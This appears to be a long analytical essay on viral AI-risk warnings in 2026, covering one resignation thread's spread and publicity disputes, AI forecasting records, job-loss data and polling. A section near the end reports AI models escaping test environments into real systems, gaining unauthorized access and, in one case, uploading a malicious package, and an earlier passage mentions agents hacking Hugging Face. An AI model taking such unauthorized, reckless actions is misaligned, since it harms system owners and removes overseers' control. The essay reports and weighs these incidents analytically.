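People who saw Sharma's post were more likely to repost it, however. It got about 5 reposts per 1,000 views, while Coxon's got about 1 (164,000 reposts from 169 million views). Sharma's viewers were probably mostly people who already followed AI safety, and Coxon's included millions who did not. Coxon's post reached more people who had never looked for it, perhaps through X's recommendations and very large accounts. Its lower repost rate suggests that it did not spread mainly because viewers were unusually eager to share it.

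### The dispute over Coxon's background and publicity

Critics objected first to the phrase "three years", because Coxon had spent most of that time at OpenAI. He told Axios he had been at Anthropic for four months, two short of the six he needed for his shares to vest. The Daily Caller, cited by paddo, reported that he joined in July 2026, and some critics said he had been there only six weeks.

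These accounts cannot all be right. Someone who joined at the beginning of July would have worked about ten weeks by September 8 and been almost four months from vesting, rather than two. The start date affects how close he was to the shares he gave up, but it has little bearing on his warning, because Hubinger, Marks and Benton could judge the warning from their own work at Anthropic. Coxon's thread was literally accurate about the three years, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean he had long experience at both companies.

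The larger dispute was about publicity. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared, according to paddo, and three accounts that work on AI policy shared the thread with comments within 15 minutes. The newspaper had evidently agreed to an embargo, meaning a set time before which it would not publish. paddo considers this ordinary for anyone who leaves a job with a message to share, and adds that Amodei's essay on pacing AI, published on September 12, also had a coordinated launch. The arrangement was not very secret, since anyone who read the article could see that Coxon had already talked to the paper.

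MindStudio's account names groups whose staff shared the thread early, including Encode AI and the AI Futures Project, and traces some of their funding to Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. It also reports that Coxon received a scholarship in 2022 from a program funded by the philanthropy of Dustin Moskovitz, another Anthropic investor. MindStudio acknowledges that quick sharing and common funders also fit a small community whose members know one another and hold the same fears. Its account calls Coxon "Jacob Kaczynski" throughout, which casts doubt on its other details. If Anthropic's investors were behind the thread, they funded an attack on their own company shortly before it sold shares to the public. A simpler explanation is that some wealthy people who fear AI have both invested in it and donated to groups that warn about it.

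Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who is trying to build human-level AI, argues in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that the public got the order of events in Coxon's life wrong. He describes Coxon as a longtime believer in AI doom who entered the industry and then chose when to speak out, with help from people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Goertzel still thinks Coxon's fears are sincere. If Coxon did worry about AI before he joined OpenAI, that weakens the picture of an engineer shocked by what he saw, but it does not change what Hubinger wrote.

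The most specific accusation came on September 24 from Pirate Wires, a technology and politics publication. The forum post *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026) reproduces its announcement. Coxon had insisted he was not working with any third-party organizations, but according to unnamed sources, a public relations firm called DEY. was booking his interviews. The firm represents many prominent people in AI safety. One source, who according to Pirate Wires had direct knowledge, also alleged that DEY. had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, a well-known advocate on AI risk, to coincide with Coxon's announcement.

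The announcement names none of these sources and includes no reply from Coxon or DEY. It also does not give the date of Coxon's denial. He could have made it truthfully and accepted help later, when interview requests were pouring in. He might also have meant advocacy groups and not a publicist. The allegation about Soares is more serious, because it would mean the firm knew the timing beforehand. Even so, a planned announcement would not mean the fear was invented. Mike Solana, the founder of Pirate Wires, has been an executive at Founders Fund, which led the investment in Gamgee and has also backed AI companies. These ties do not refute the Pirate Wires report, just as Coxon's scholarship does not refute his thread.

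A quotation attributed to Jensen Huang of Nvidia, calling the thread "outlandish", circulated at the same time. paddo looked for a primary source, found none and left the quotation out of the argument. Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, so the remark is something Huang might plausibly say, which makes people less likely to check it.

### Four explanations for the spread

paddo's explanation is that Anthropic's staff confirmed the story. After earlier resignations the companies' employees mostly kept quiet, but this time the head of alignment research agreed within hours and attached a number. X builds the time of posting into each post's identification number, and those numbers put Hubinger's reply about 83 minutes after Coxon's first message, Benton's after three and a half hours and Marks's after a little over six. So the confirmations came early enough to have caused much of the spread.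 They may also have been a result of it, since employees had more reason to reply to a thread that everyone they knew was reading. Amodei's remark that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" came on September 13, too late to explain the first 150 million views.

The July letter is a problem for this explanation. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg counts the letter among the earlier warnings that did not have Coxon's effect, even though it had far more people behind it, some of them more senior. The letter also weakens the common description of the Coxon episode as a preference cascade, at least for lab employees, because many of them had already spoken publicly. But it asked for policy tools, which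 is much less frightening than an alignment researcher agreeing that AI could kill all humans.

Timing is a second possible explanation. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, quotes a colleague's view that the incidents gave people a tangible example of AI going rogue when they were also worried about jobs and data centers. They may have made a September warning about AI that can "hack anything" more believable.

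But the July letter followed the first of these incidents much more closely than Coxon's thread did. Shumer's essay came out in February, months before the incidents, and had over 75 million views by Malik's count. Sharma's resignation came the same month and reached about a seventy-fifth as many people in its first two days, so the general mood in February can hardly explain both results.

Differences in content might explain why some of these posts spread further than others. Shumer told readers that AI was about to change their lives, and Coxon told them that it might kill them. Leike's most quoted line was about priorities inside one company, and Sharma's did not mention AI. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's. The underlying worry is much the same, but few people outside the industry would be equally alarmed by the two posts.

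Media coordination probably helped Coxon at the start. The Wall Street Journal lent the story its credibility, the policy accounts had followers who would care, and Coxon began a round of interviews the same day. This may have made a great difference because he had few followers of his own. In the Twitter data that Goel and colleagues analyzed, a post's popularity depended largely on its biggest single broadcast. But Hinton, who was much more famous than Coxon, announced his departure through the *New York Times* in 2023, and Lichtenberg does not consider the reaction comparable.

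In an article about OpenAI, Brockman and Leading the Future, the newsletter Obsolete disputes the claim that the whole reaction was manufactured. It argues that no campaign can produce over 100 million views in a day, because if one could, the AI industry would have a much better image. This is a strong argument that coordination alone could not have caused the reaction, but coordination may still have played a smaller role. For example, a planned launch could have given a post its first hour of attention before the public spread it further.

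Chance limits how much the other explanations can account for. In Music Lab, different songs became hits in different worlds. Coxon's thread probably had real advantages, as the best songs did. But if it were posted in eight separate worlds, with the same embargo and the same replies, it might get 150 million views in one and 10 million in another. A news story breaking an hour earlier or a celebrity being offline could make the difference, and such accidents leave few traces. Nobody planning a resignation could have counted on Sheryl Crow, the country singer, urging her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously.

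### Why these cases cannot show which cause mattered

The cases differ in too many ways to tell why some spread further than others. The table shows the two explanations that are easiest to check. "Agreed" means current employees of AI companies publicly supported the warning, and "incidents" means the warning came after the security breaches of summer 2026.

| Warning | Date | Reported views | Agreed? | Incidents? |
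|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike's resignation | May 2024 | 6.1 million | Little or not at all | No |
| Sharma's resignation | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours | Little or not at all | No |
| Shumer's essay | February 2026 | Over 75 million | Unknown | No |
| Employees' letter | July 2026 | No count | Yes | Yes |
| Coxon's thread | September 2026 | 169 million in five days | Yes | Yes |

Where both answers are known, each warning in the table had either both the staff's support and the security incidents or neither, so the table can't show which mattered more, or whether each had an effect only with the other. The letter had both and drew much less attention, while the essay came before the incidents and did very well. Explaining those two requires adding the wording, the press or luck, which leaves as many explanations as cases.

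The view counts are not strictly comparable either. Sharma's covers two days and Coxon's five, while Leike's covers more than two years. A signed letter has no view count, and many people may have read about the July letter in newspapers without seeing any post about it.

The list of cases is also biased, because Lichtenberg and others chose them after Coxon's success, as the famous warnings that he had outdone. Axios mentions other researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety, and there must be worried employees whose posts hardly anyone saw. Some of those employees may have had colleagues who agreed with them, or a journalist ready to publish. If many did, then neither the confirmation nor the embargo explains Coxon's success, but nobody has collected those posts.

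## How accurate have widely shared AI stories been?

The number of people who saw Coxon's thread is not evidence of whether he is right. Checking a viral story's accuracy requires picking out a claim, noting its date, choosing a test the claim could pass or fail, and looking at the result. Many stories don't contain a claim clear enough to test. For example, Shumer expected most people to be "blindsided" by AI, but it is hard to say what would count as being blindsided.

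Old forecasts are easier to score because their deadlines have passed. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years. A computer did so after 39 years. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and in 1985 they could not. In 1970 a magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he later insisted that he had been misquoted. All three predictions are in the *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026), an anonymous website.

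### Forecasts of what AI can do

Recent forecasters, by contrast, have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most. AI researchers underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18.

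The table lists some of these forecasts alongside others from a survey about 2025, which the research group Epoch AI scored. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. LiveCodeBench Pro and SWE-bench Verified test programming.

| Forecast | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
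| Todd: LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters: combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 | OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one in September 2026 |
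| 2025 survey: FrontierMath | 40% by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| 2025 survey: SWE-bench Verified | 88% by the end of 2025 | 81% |

Todd gives two reasons for his misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he set his forecasts about halfway between the new pace and the old one. He also misjudged how scores rise. If one score goes from 2% to 4%, the equivalent gain over the same period for a score of 10% is to 20%, not 12%.

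The FrontierMath miss is less typical than it looks. The 2025 survey's median forecast for the end of 2025 was higher than Todd's forecast for the end of 2026, and it was almost exactly right. The survey's worst miss was on a cybersecurity test, where it was 20 points too low. Todd also chose which forecasts to score, and he had argued since early 2025 that AI would advance quickly, so a finding that others expected slower progress supports his own view. But he also reports his errors in the other direction, such as his prediction that the leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, which may prove too high.

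### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, describes how AI might progress through the end of 2027. In the scenario, AI takes over programming at the leading company, speeds up its own development and becomes superintelligent that year. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten.

Many readers took the title as a prediction that this would probably happen in 2027. The team thought 2027 was the most likely single year, which is a weaker claim. For example, a forecaster might give an event a 10% chance in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and smaller chances in each year after that. The most likely year is then 2027, but there is a 70% chance that the event comes later, and the median is 2029. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the launch that Kokotajlo's median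 was 2028 and other members' medians were later, and suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" one.

The team has since graded its early predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised this to about 75% in July. The best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the average made the scenario look more accurate than it was, because by the team's own estimate the boost that AI gave to programmers was only 17% of what it had predicted. A reply, apparently from the team, pointed to revenue, which had by then overtaken the scenario. According to Todd's figures, Anthropic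 was earning around $65 billion a year in September 2026, when the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion.

Kokotajlo's dates moved later and then earlier. By the start of 2026, his median for fully automated programming, an early step in the scenario, had moved to late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it up to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

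Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on evidence from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models and had examined Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current extra speed. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, this matches the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. They calculate that this is five months ahead of the original scenario. Their own model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

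This relies heavily on one estimate. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, and the public version of its report leaves out some of the supporting evidence. At 1.1, the same calculation shows AI having almost no effect. The November update is therefore a new forecast, and with the deadline at the end of 2027, it does not yet show that the old one was right.

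### "47% of jobs"

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford published *The Future of Employment*, the source of the claim that computers will take 47% of American jobs. They asked machine-learning researchers to judge whether computers could do each of 70 occupations. They trained a statistical model on those judgments, using official ratings of how much each occupation depends on skills such as persuasion, originality and manual dexterity. When they then applied the model to 702 occupations, those it scored above 70% employed 47% of American workers.

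The figure therefore measures how many jobs computers might be able to do, "perhaps" within "a decade or two". Frey and Osborne wrote that they did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually disappear. As a forecast of job losses, the claim is doing badly, since American payrolls grew by more than 20 million between 2013 and 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

Estimates also depend on whether researchers assess whole occupations or the work that individuals do. A 2016 study for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, by Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn took the second approach and put 9% of American jobs at high risk of automation. Some of Frey and Osborne's occupation rankings have also held up better than others. Their model gave telemarketers a 99% chance of being automatable and software developers who write applications only 4%. Software development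 is now one of the occupations economists watch most closely for the effects of AI.

Geoffrey Hinton made a more specific forecast in 2016. He said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they did. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and Hinton now admits he was wrong, according to Bolt's (2026) commentary on the conservative site Townhall, *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*.

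### Job losses since ChatGPT

More recent warnings are about language models. In May 2025, Amodei forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years, a period that ends in 2030. The best American data so far are in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, for which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in their sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. They found no sign of economy-wide job losses from AI.

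Young workers are the exception. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations over the same period and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. The study's headline figure of a 19% gap comes from dividing 0.89 by 1.10, which gives 0.81. Most of the gap comes from employers hiring fewer young workers, and nearly half of it comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the figure does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs.

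Anyone who followed the study through the news would also get the trend wrong, because the headline figures were calculated in different ways. Earlier versions led with declines of 13% and then 16%, which came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm. The 19% comes from a simpler comparison. That comparison showed a gap of 15% in July 2025, so the gap has widened by four points in a year, not the six that the headline figures suggest.

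Whether AI caused the gap is a separate question. Iscenko and Millet (2026), two economists at Google, called the diagnosis "flawed". Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, answer that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked and remains when they leave out technology firms. But they concede that it shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. They present their figures as descriptions, not as estimates of AI's effect.

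France shows a similar pattern. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France on October 8, 2026, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. They also found that fewer people were leaving their jobs and that total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI heavily and other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reported the finding as 75,000 fewer permanent hires of young people a year. The headline of Rahmoune (2026), in *Alerte sur l'emploi des jeunes*, published the day after the study, was that AI had "destroyed" 75,000 permanent jobs a year. But a drop in hiring is not the same as a loss of existing jobs, particularly when fewer people are leaving.

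Statistics Canada found little reason to blame AI for a fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. The news site Head Topics reported in November 2026 that hiring of young people in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

The claim that AI has already caused mass unemployment is false, and the claim that it has affected no one's job prospects is probably false too. The evidence doesn't rule out a much larger effect later, since employers usually stop hiring before they dismiss people.

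### Danger that has happened and danger that has not

The 2023 story of a drone that killed its operator was false, but it illustrated the testable worry that an AI system given a goal may ignore the limits placed on it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

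Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, which exclude a separate case reported by British government testers. Warnings that AI would take unauthorized actions in the real world have therefore come true. The incidents do not support the stronger claim that models are plotting against their makers, though Anthropic was investigating its own products and stands to benefit from that conclusion.

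Nobody can score estimates of human extinction in the same way, because survival would be only weak evidence for one estimate over another, and extinction would leave nobody to compare them. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2036 at 10%, roughly Hubinger's figure, and another puts it at 1%. The first gives survival a 90% chance and the second 99%, so if humanity survives, someone who trusted them equally beforehand should then favor the second by only about 52 to 48.

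Ordinary forecasts can be tested by collecting many of them and checking whether about a tenth of the events given a 10% chance occur. This does not work for an event that can happen only once, and the forecasters' records on other questions are only a partial guide. Researchers who expected AI to take until 2054 to solve a great mathematics problem underestimated its progress, but that error does not show whether their typical 5% estimate for human extinction or similar disempowerment was too high or too low.

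### Why famous stories are a bad sample

If surprising stories spread more, the stories that most people hear will be less accurate than forecasts in general, even if nobody exaggerates. Suppose experts make 1,000 forecasts, of which 900 are unremarkable and 100 are startling. If 60% of the unremarkable forecasts and 20% of the startling ones come true, 56% are right overall. But if 1% of the unremarkable forecasts and 20% of the startling ones go viral, the public hears 9 of the first kind and 20 of the second, and only about a third of those come true. The numbers are invented, but the effect does not depend on them much.

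The public in this example would also get a false picture of the experts, because startling forecasts make up a tenth of what experts say but two-thirds of what people hear. Something similar happened with *AI 2027*, whose fastest plausible version became famous.

An unusual view can still be right. In December 2024 the typical researcher thought AI would take decades to solve great mathematical problems. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted it would happen sooner, and Gary Marcus dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy". Fourteen months later OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, and by October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

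Collections of mistakes, like viral stories, are selective. The *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* sorts forecasts into "falsified" and "open", with no category for those that came true, so it cannot show how often AI forecasters are wrong.

### Errors in both directions

| Claim | Date | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines will do any human work within 20 years | 1965 | Could they by 1985? | Wrong |
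| AI will make radiologists unnecessary | 2016 | Do hospitals still need them? | Wrong so far |
| Superhuman AI in 2027 | April 2025 | Does it exist by the end of 2027? | Not yet due |
| AI will soon solve important open problems in mathematics | July 2025 | Has it solved any? | Right, hundreds by October 2026 |
| AI has stalled | August 2025 | Have scores on hard tests stopped rising? | Wrong |
| AI has caused mass job losses | 2025–26 | Has total employment fallen? | Wrong so far |
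| AI will break out of tests into real systems | Before 2026 | Has it happened? | Right, summer 2026 |

Claims that AI had stalled became popular after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 to widespread disappointment. Some readers took this as support for the Normalcy view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied that these readers might not have understood their thesis, which does not depend on one disappointing model. Within about a year, the best FrontierMath score rose from 40% or less to 94%.

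Skeptics who told the public that AI was going nowhere were as wrong as the enthusiasts of 1965, and their error became clear much sooner. Whether AI companies are a financial bubble is still an open question, because a useful technology can be overpriced.

Skeptics did better on the economy. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and there has been none. An older analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had similarly underestimated progress on benchmarks and, to a lesser extent, overestimated economic indicators. AI companies' revenue is now an exception, because it has grown faster than almost anyone predicted.

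## Do these stories change what the public believes?

A story's accuracy is a poor guide to how many people it persuades. Experiments are the best way to establish a story's effect, because the researchers decide who reads it. So far, they have found that warnings of catastrophe make readers somewhat more worried about it, at least for the next few minutes. Polls cover the whole public but rarely show why an answer changed, and none has shown that a particular story changed national opinion.

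### Experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three experiments from the first half of 2024. They recruited 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain, 10,800 in total, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

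The table compares people who read the existential headlines with people who read none. An asterisk marks a difference that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction was needed because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, a few will look significant by chance. A dash means the experiment did not use the measure.

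| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential disaster (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI can cause existential disaster (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI can cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI can cause present harms (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Present harms are likely (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Present harms would have a large impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

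The headlines raised concern about catastrophe slightly, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. That is equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one point and the rest not changing. The size of the effect also depends on the scale. In June, when the same people gave both kinds of rating, the rise was about 6% of the five-point scale's range but only 3% of the ten-point scale's.

The clearest result comes from the vaguest question, which asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the problem. A person can think that AI could destroy humanity and still be confident that it won't. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this ambiguity after the first experiment and added the separate ratings of likelihood and impact.

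Participants rated present harms higher than existential ones for both capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the two about equally for impact, which, taken literally, would mean they thought the end of humanity matters about as much as bias or misinformation. Most people probably chose a high number for anything that sounded bad, so small changes in these ratings are hard to interpret.

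A longer text has a stronger effect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave American volunteers seven or eight pages of articles and asked for their views before and after. They mainly wanted to test whether describing AI in human terms, such as "how they think", changes what readers believe about it. It made little or no difference among the 718 people who read neutral explanations of the technology. But another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of published articles, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Their views shifted substantially, and they began to describe AI in more human terms.

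Hou and colleagues included the Doomsday packet to check whether a single sitting could change anyone's mind, and it did. But these readers were paid to finish the articles and had to pass a comprehension test, unlike people who scroll past a viral post. Both teams also measured opinions in the same session, so someone who had just read three alarming articles could easily guess what the researchers were looking for. Neither team surveyed anyone again a month later. By then the effect might have faded, or it might have grown if participants had kept seeing the same warning, since repetition makes claims seem truer. Neither team also tested a denial narrative, such as the claim that 95% of AI pilots fail.

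### Does talk of doom distract from present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test an argument that became prominent in 2023. Critics argued that people have limited attention, and that a spectacular danger that may never arrive will use it up while AI systems treat real people unfairly. In June, a few weeks after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, *Nature* published an editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial in a reply to critics who want to set the subject aside. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American*, adding that too much AI research comes from company laboratories or industry-funded academics.

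The evidence is mostly against the argument that existential headlines distract individual readers from present harms. In February, those headlines made people slightly more worried about present harms too. The one result that supports the argument is a fall of 0.42 in that worry in May, which just missed significance after the correction. A month later, with a larger sample, the difference was +0.11. A simple average of the two is a fall of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale, which is too small to matter much even if it is real.

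The study's title is firmer than that. Hoes put it better in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. She does not seem to have hoped for this result. She called the existential scenarios "sci-fi doom" when she announced it, a sign, according to the essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, that any bias ran the other way.

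The experiments do not test the distraction argument as it applies to institutions, such as newspapers with limited front-page space and foundations with limited budgets. Suppose an editor drops an investigation of a biased welfare algorithm to make room for a story about extinction. Readers may worry about bias as much as they did the day before, but the distraction has still happened, because they never learned about the algorithm. Hoes and Gilardi compared people who read doom headlines with people who read nothing, so their comparison leaves out the concern that the missing story would have raised.

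*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes the same distinction. It cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI make documented social and environmental harms less visible, but it treats funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. A frightening story may also take attention from subjects unrelated to AI and leave more for every kind of AI problem. Finding out would require tracking money, staff and press coverage, which can't be done with survey questions.

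### Which warnings would make people act?

Campaigners care more about whether a warning gets people to sign a petition than whether people believe it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, so each person saw each message about three times.

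Jobs ranked first, children also scored high, and existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six. Trippenbach and colleagues explain this with findings from psychology that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own lives.

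The method ranks the themes against each other, so one has to come last even if all of them work. Nobody signed a petition or called a representative during the test, and there was no control group that saw no messages. Each theme was also represented by only three messages. Mental health scored badly largely because of one line about an AI therapist that made its user "doubt what's even real anymore", and its average rose to zero when the researchers left that line out. A better-written warning about extinction might also have scored higher.

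The researchers work in advocacy, at the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. Their conclusion, that campaigns should build support for AI rules by talking about jobs and children, suits organizations that run such campaigns. But they also take the risk of extinction seriously and write that early warnings of "mortal danger" moved them to act, so they had some reason to hope the same warnings would work on everyone else.

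### September 2026, before and after

Jacob Coxon's resignation thread of September 8 is a rough natural test because it reached far more people than any earlier warning from inside the industry. If it changed many minds, answers to the same poll question should differ between the summer and late September.

Very few poll questions allow a comparison over time. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published on March 30, 2026, reported that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. A second Quinnipiac poll with the same title, published on September 30, put the figure at 53%. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's was similar, the margin for the difference is about 4.7 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of nearly 7 points to a rise of nearly 3.

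| Question | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Gallup: more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| YouGov: "concerned" about advances in AI | 47% (March 2025) | 47% (spring 2026) |
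| Rutgers: angry about AI | 19% (late 2024) | 30% (August 2026) |

Only Quinnipiac has results from after the thread. The other polls provide a baseline, and they don't agree with one another. Quinnipiac's figure rose by 11 points in the year to March 2026. Over almost the same period, YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026) asked Americans an identically worded question. The shares answering "concerned" and "cautious" did not change, while the share answering "skeptical" fell from 44% to 38%.

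Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) has the longest series on whether Americans are more concerned than excited about AI. The question's wording has been the same since December 2022, after a slightly different version in 2021. Nearly all of the increase came between December 2022 and August 2023, when the share who were more concerned rose from 38% to 52%. ChatGPT was spreading then, and so were the first famous warnings, including the call for a pause, Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement. The national figure has barely moved since, while *AI 2027*, Shumer's essay and other stories spread. Among adults under 30, however, the share rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026.

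Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) appears to show a sharp turn in opinion since 2025 but no change since 2023. Gallup published it in July, so Coxon would not have been needed to explain a September poll that showed more worry than the previous year's. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) also found anger rising before September. The trend extends beyond the US. Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) found that the share of Australians who think AI's risks outweigh its benefits rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in 2026.

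Other polls from September have no earlier figure for comparison. In a Politico survey of more than 2,000 adults, about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described the result accurately. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) overstated the same answers by calling them terror, and the "now" in its title implies a change that one poll cannot show.

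CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on September 18 that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. But the poll questions CBS News (2026) published in May were about other subjects, such as jobs and the aims of AI companies. In that poll, 78% thought the companies were trying to gain more power.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) is the best evidence on the other side. YouGov took that poll on September 18–21, and its title reports a rise in concern that Quinnipiac did not find. Both can be right, because Quinnipiac's question was about daily life, and a thread about human extinction could frighten people without changing what they expect from AI at work or at the doctor's. Quinnipiac also asked about human survival, and 73% said they were very or somewhat concerned. That question would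 be the natural place to look for an effect, but the March release does not include it. The March release reports that 80% were concerned about AI in general, but comparing that figure with the 73% would not show that concern had fallen, because the questions are different.

### How the wording moves the extinction figure

In September 2026, the share of Americans who feared that AI would wipe out humanity ranged from 17% to 73%, depending on the question asked.

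| Asked by | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, September | "Almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity | 17% |
| The Argument, May–June | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| YouGov, early 2026 | Concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% |
| Politico, September | At least a "moderate" chance that AI could destroy humanity | About 66% |
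| Quinnipiac, September | Concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten" human survival | 73% |

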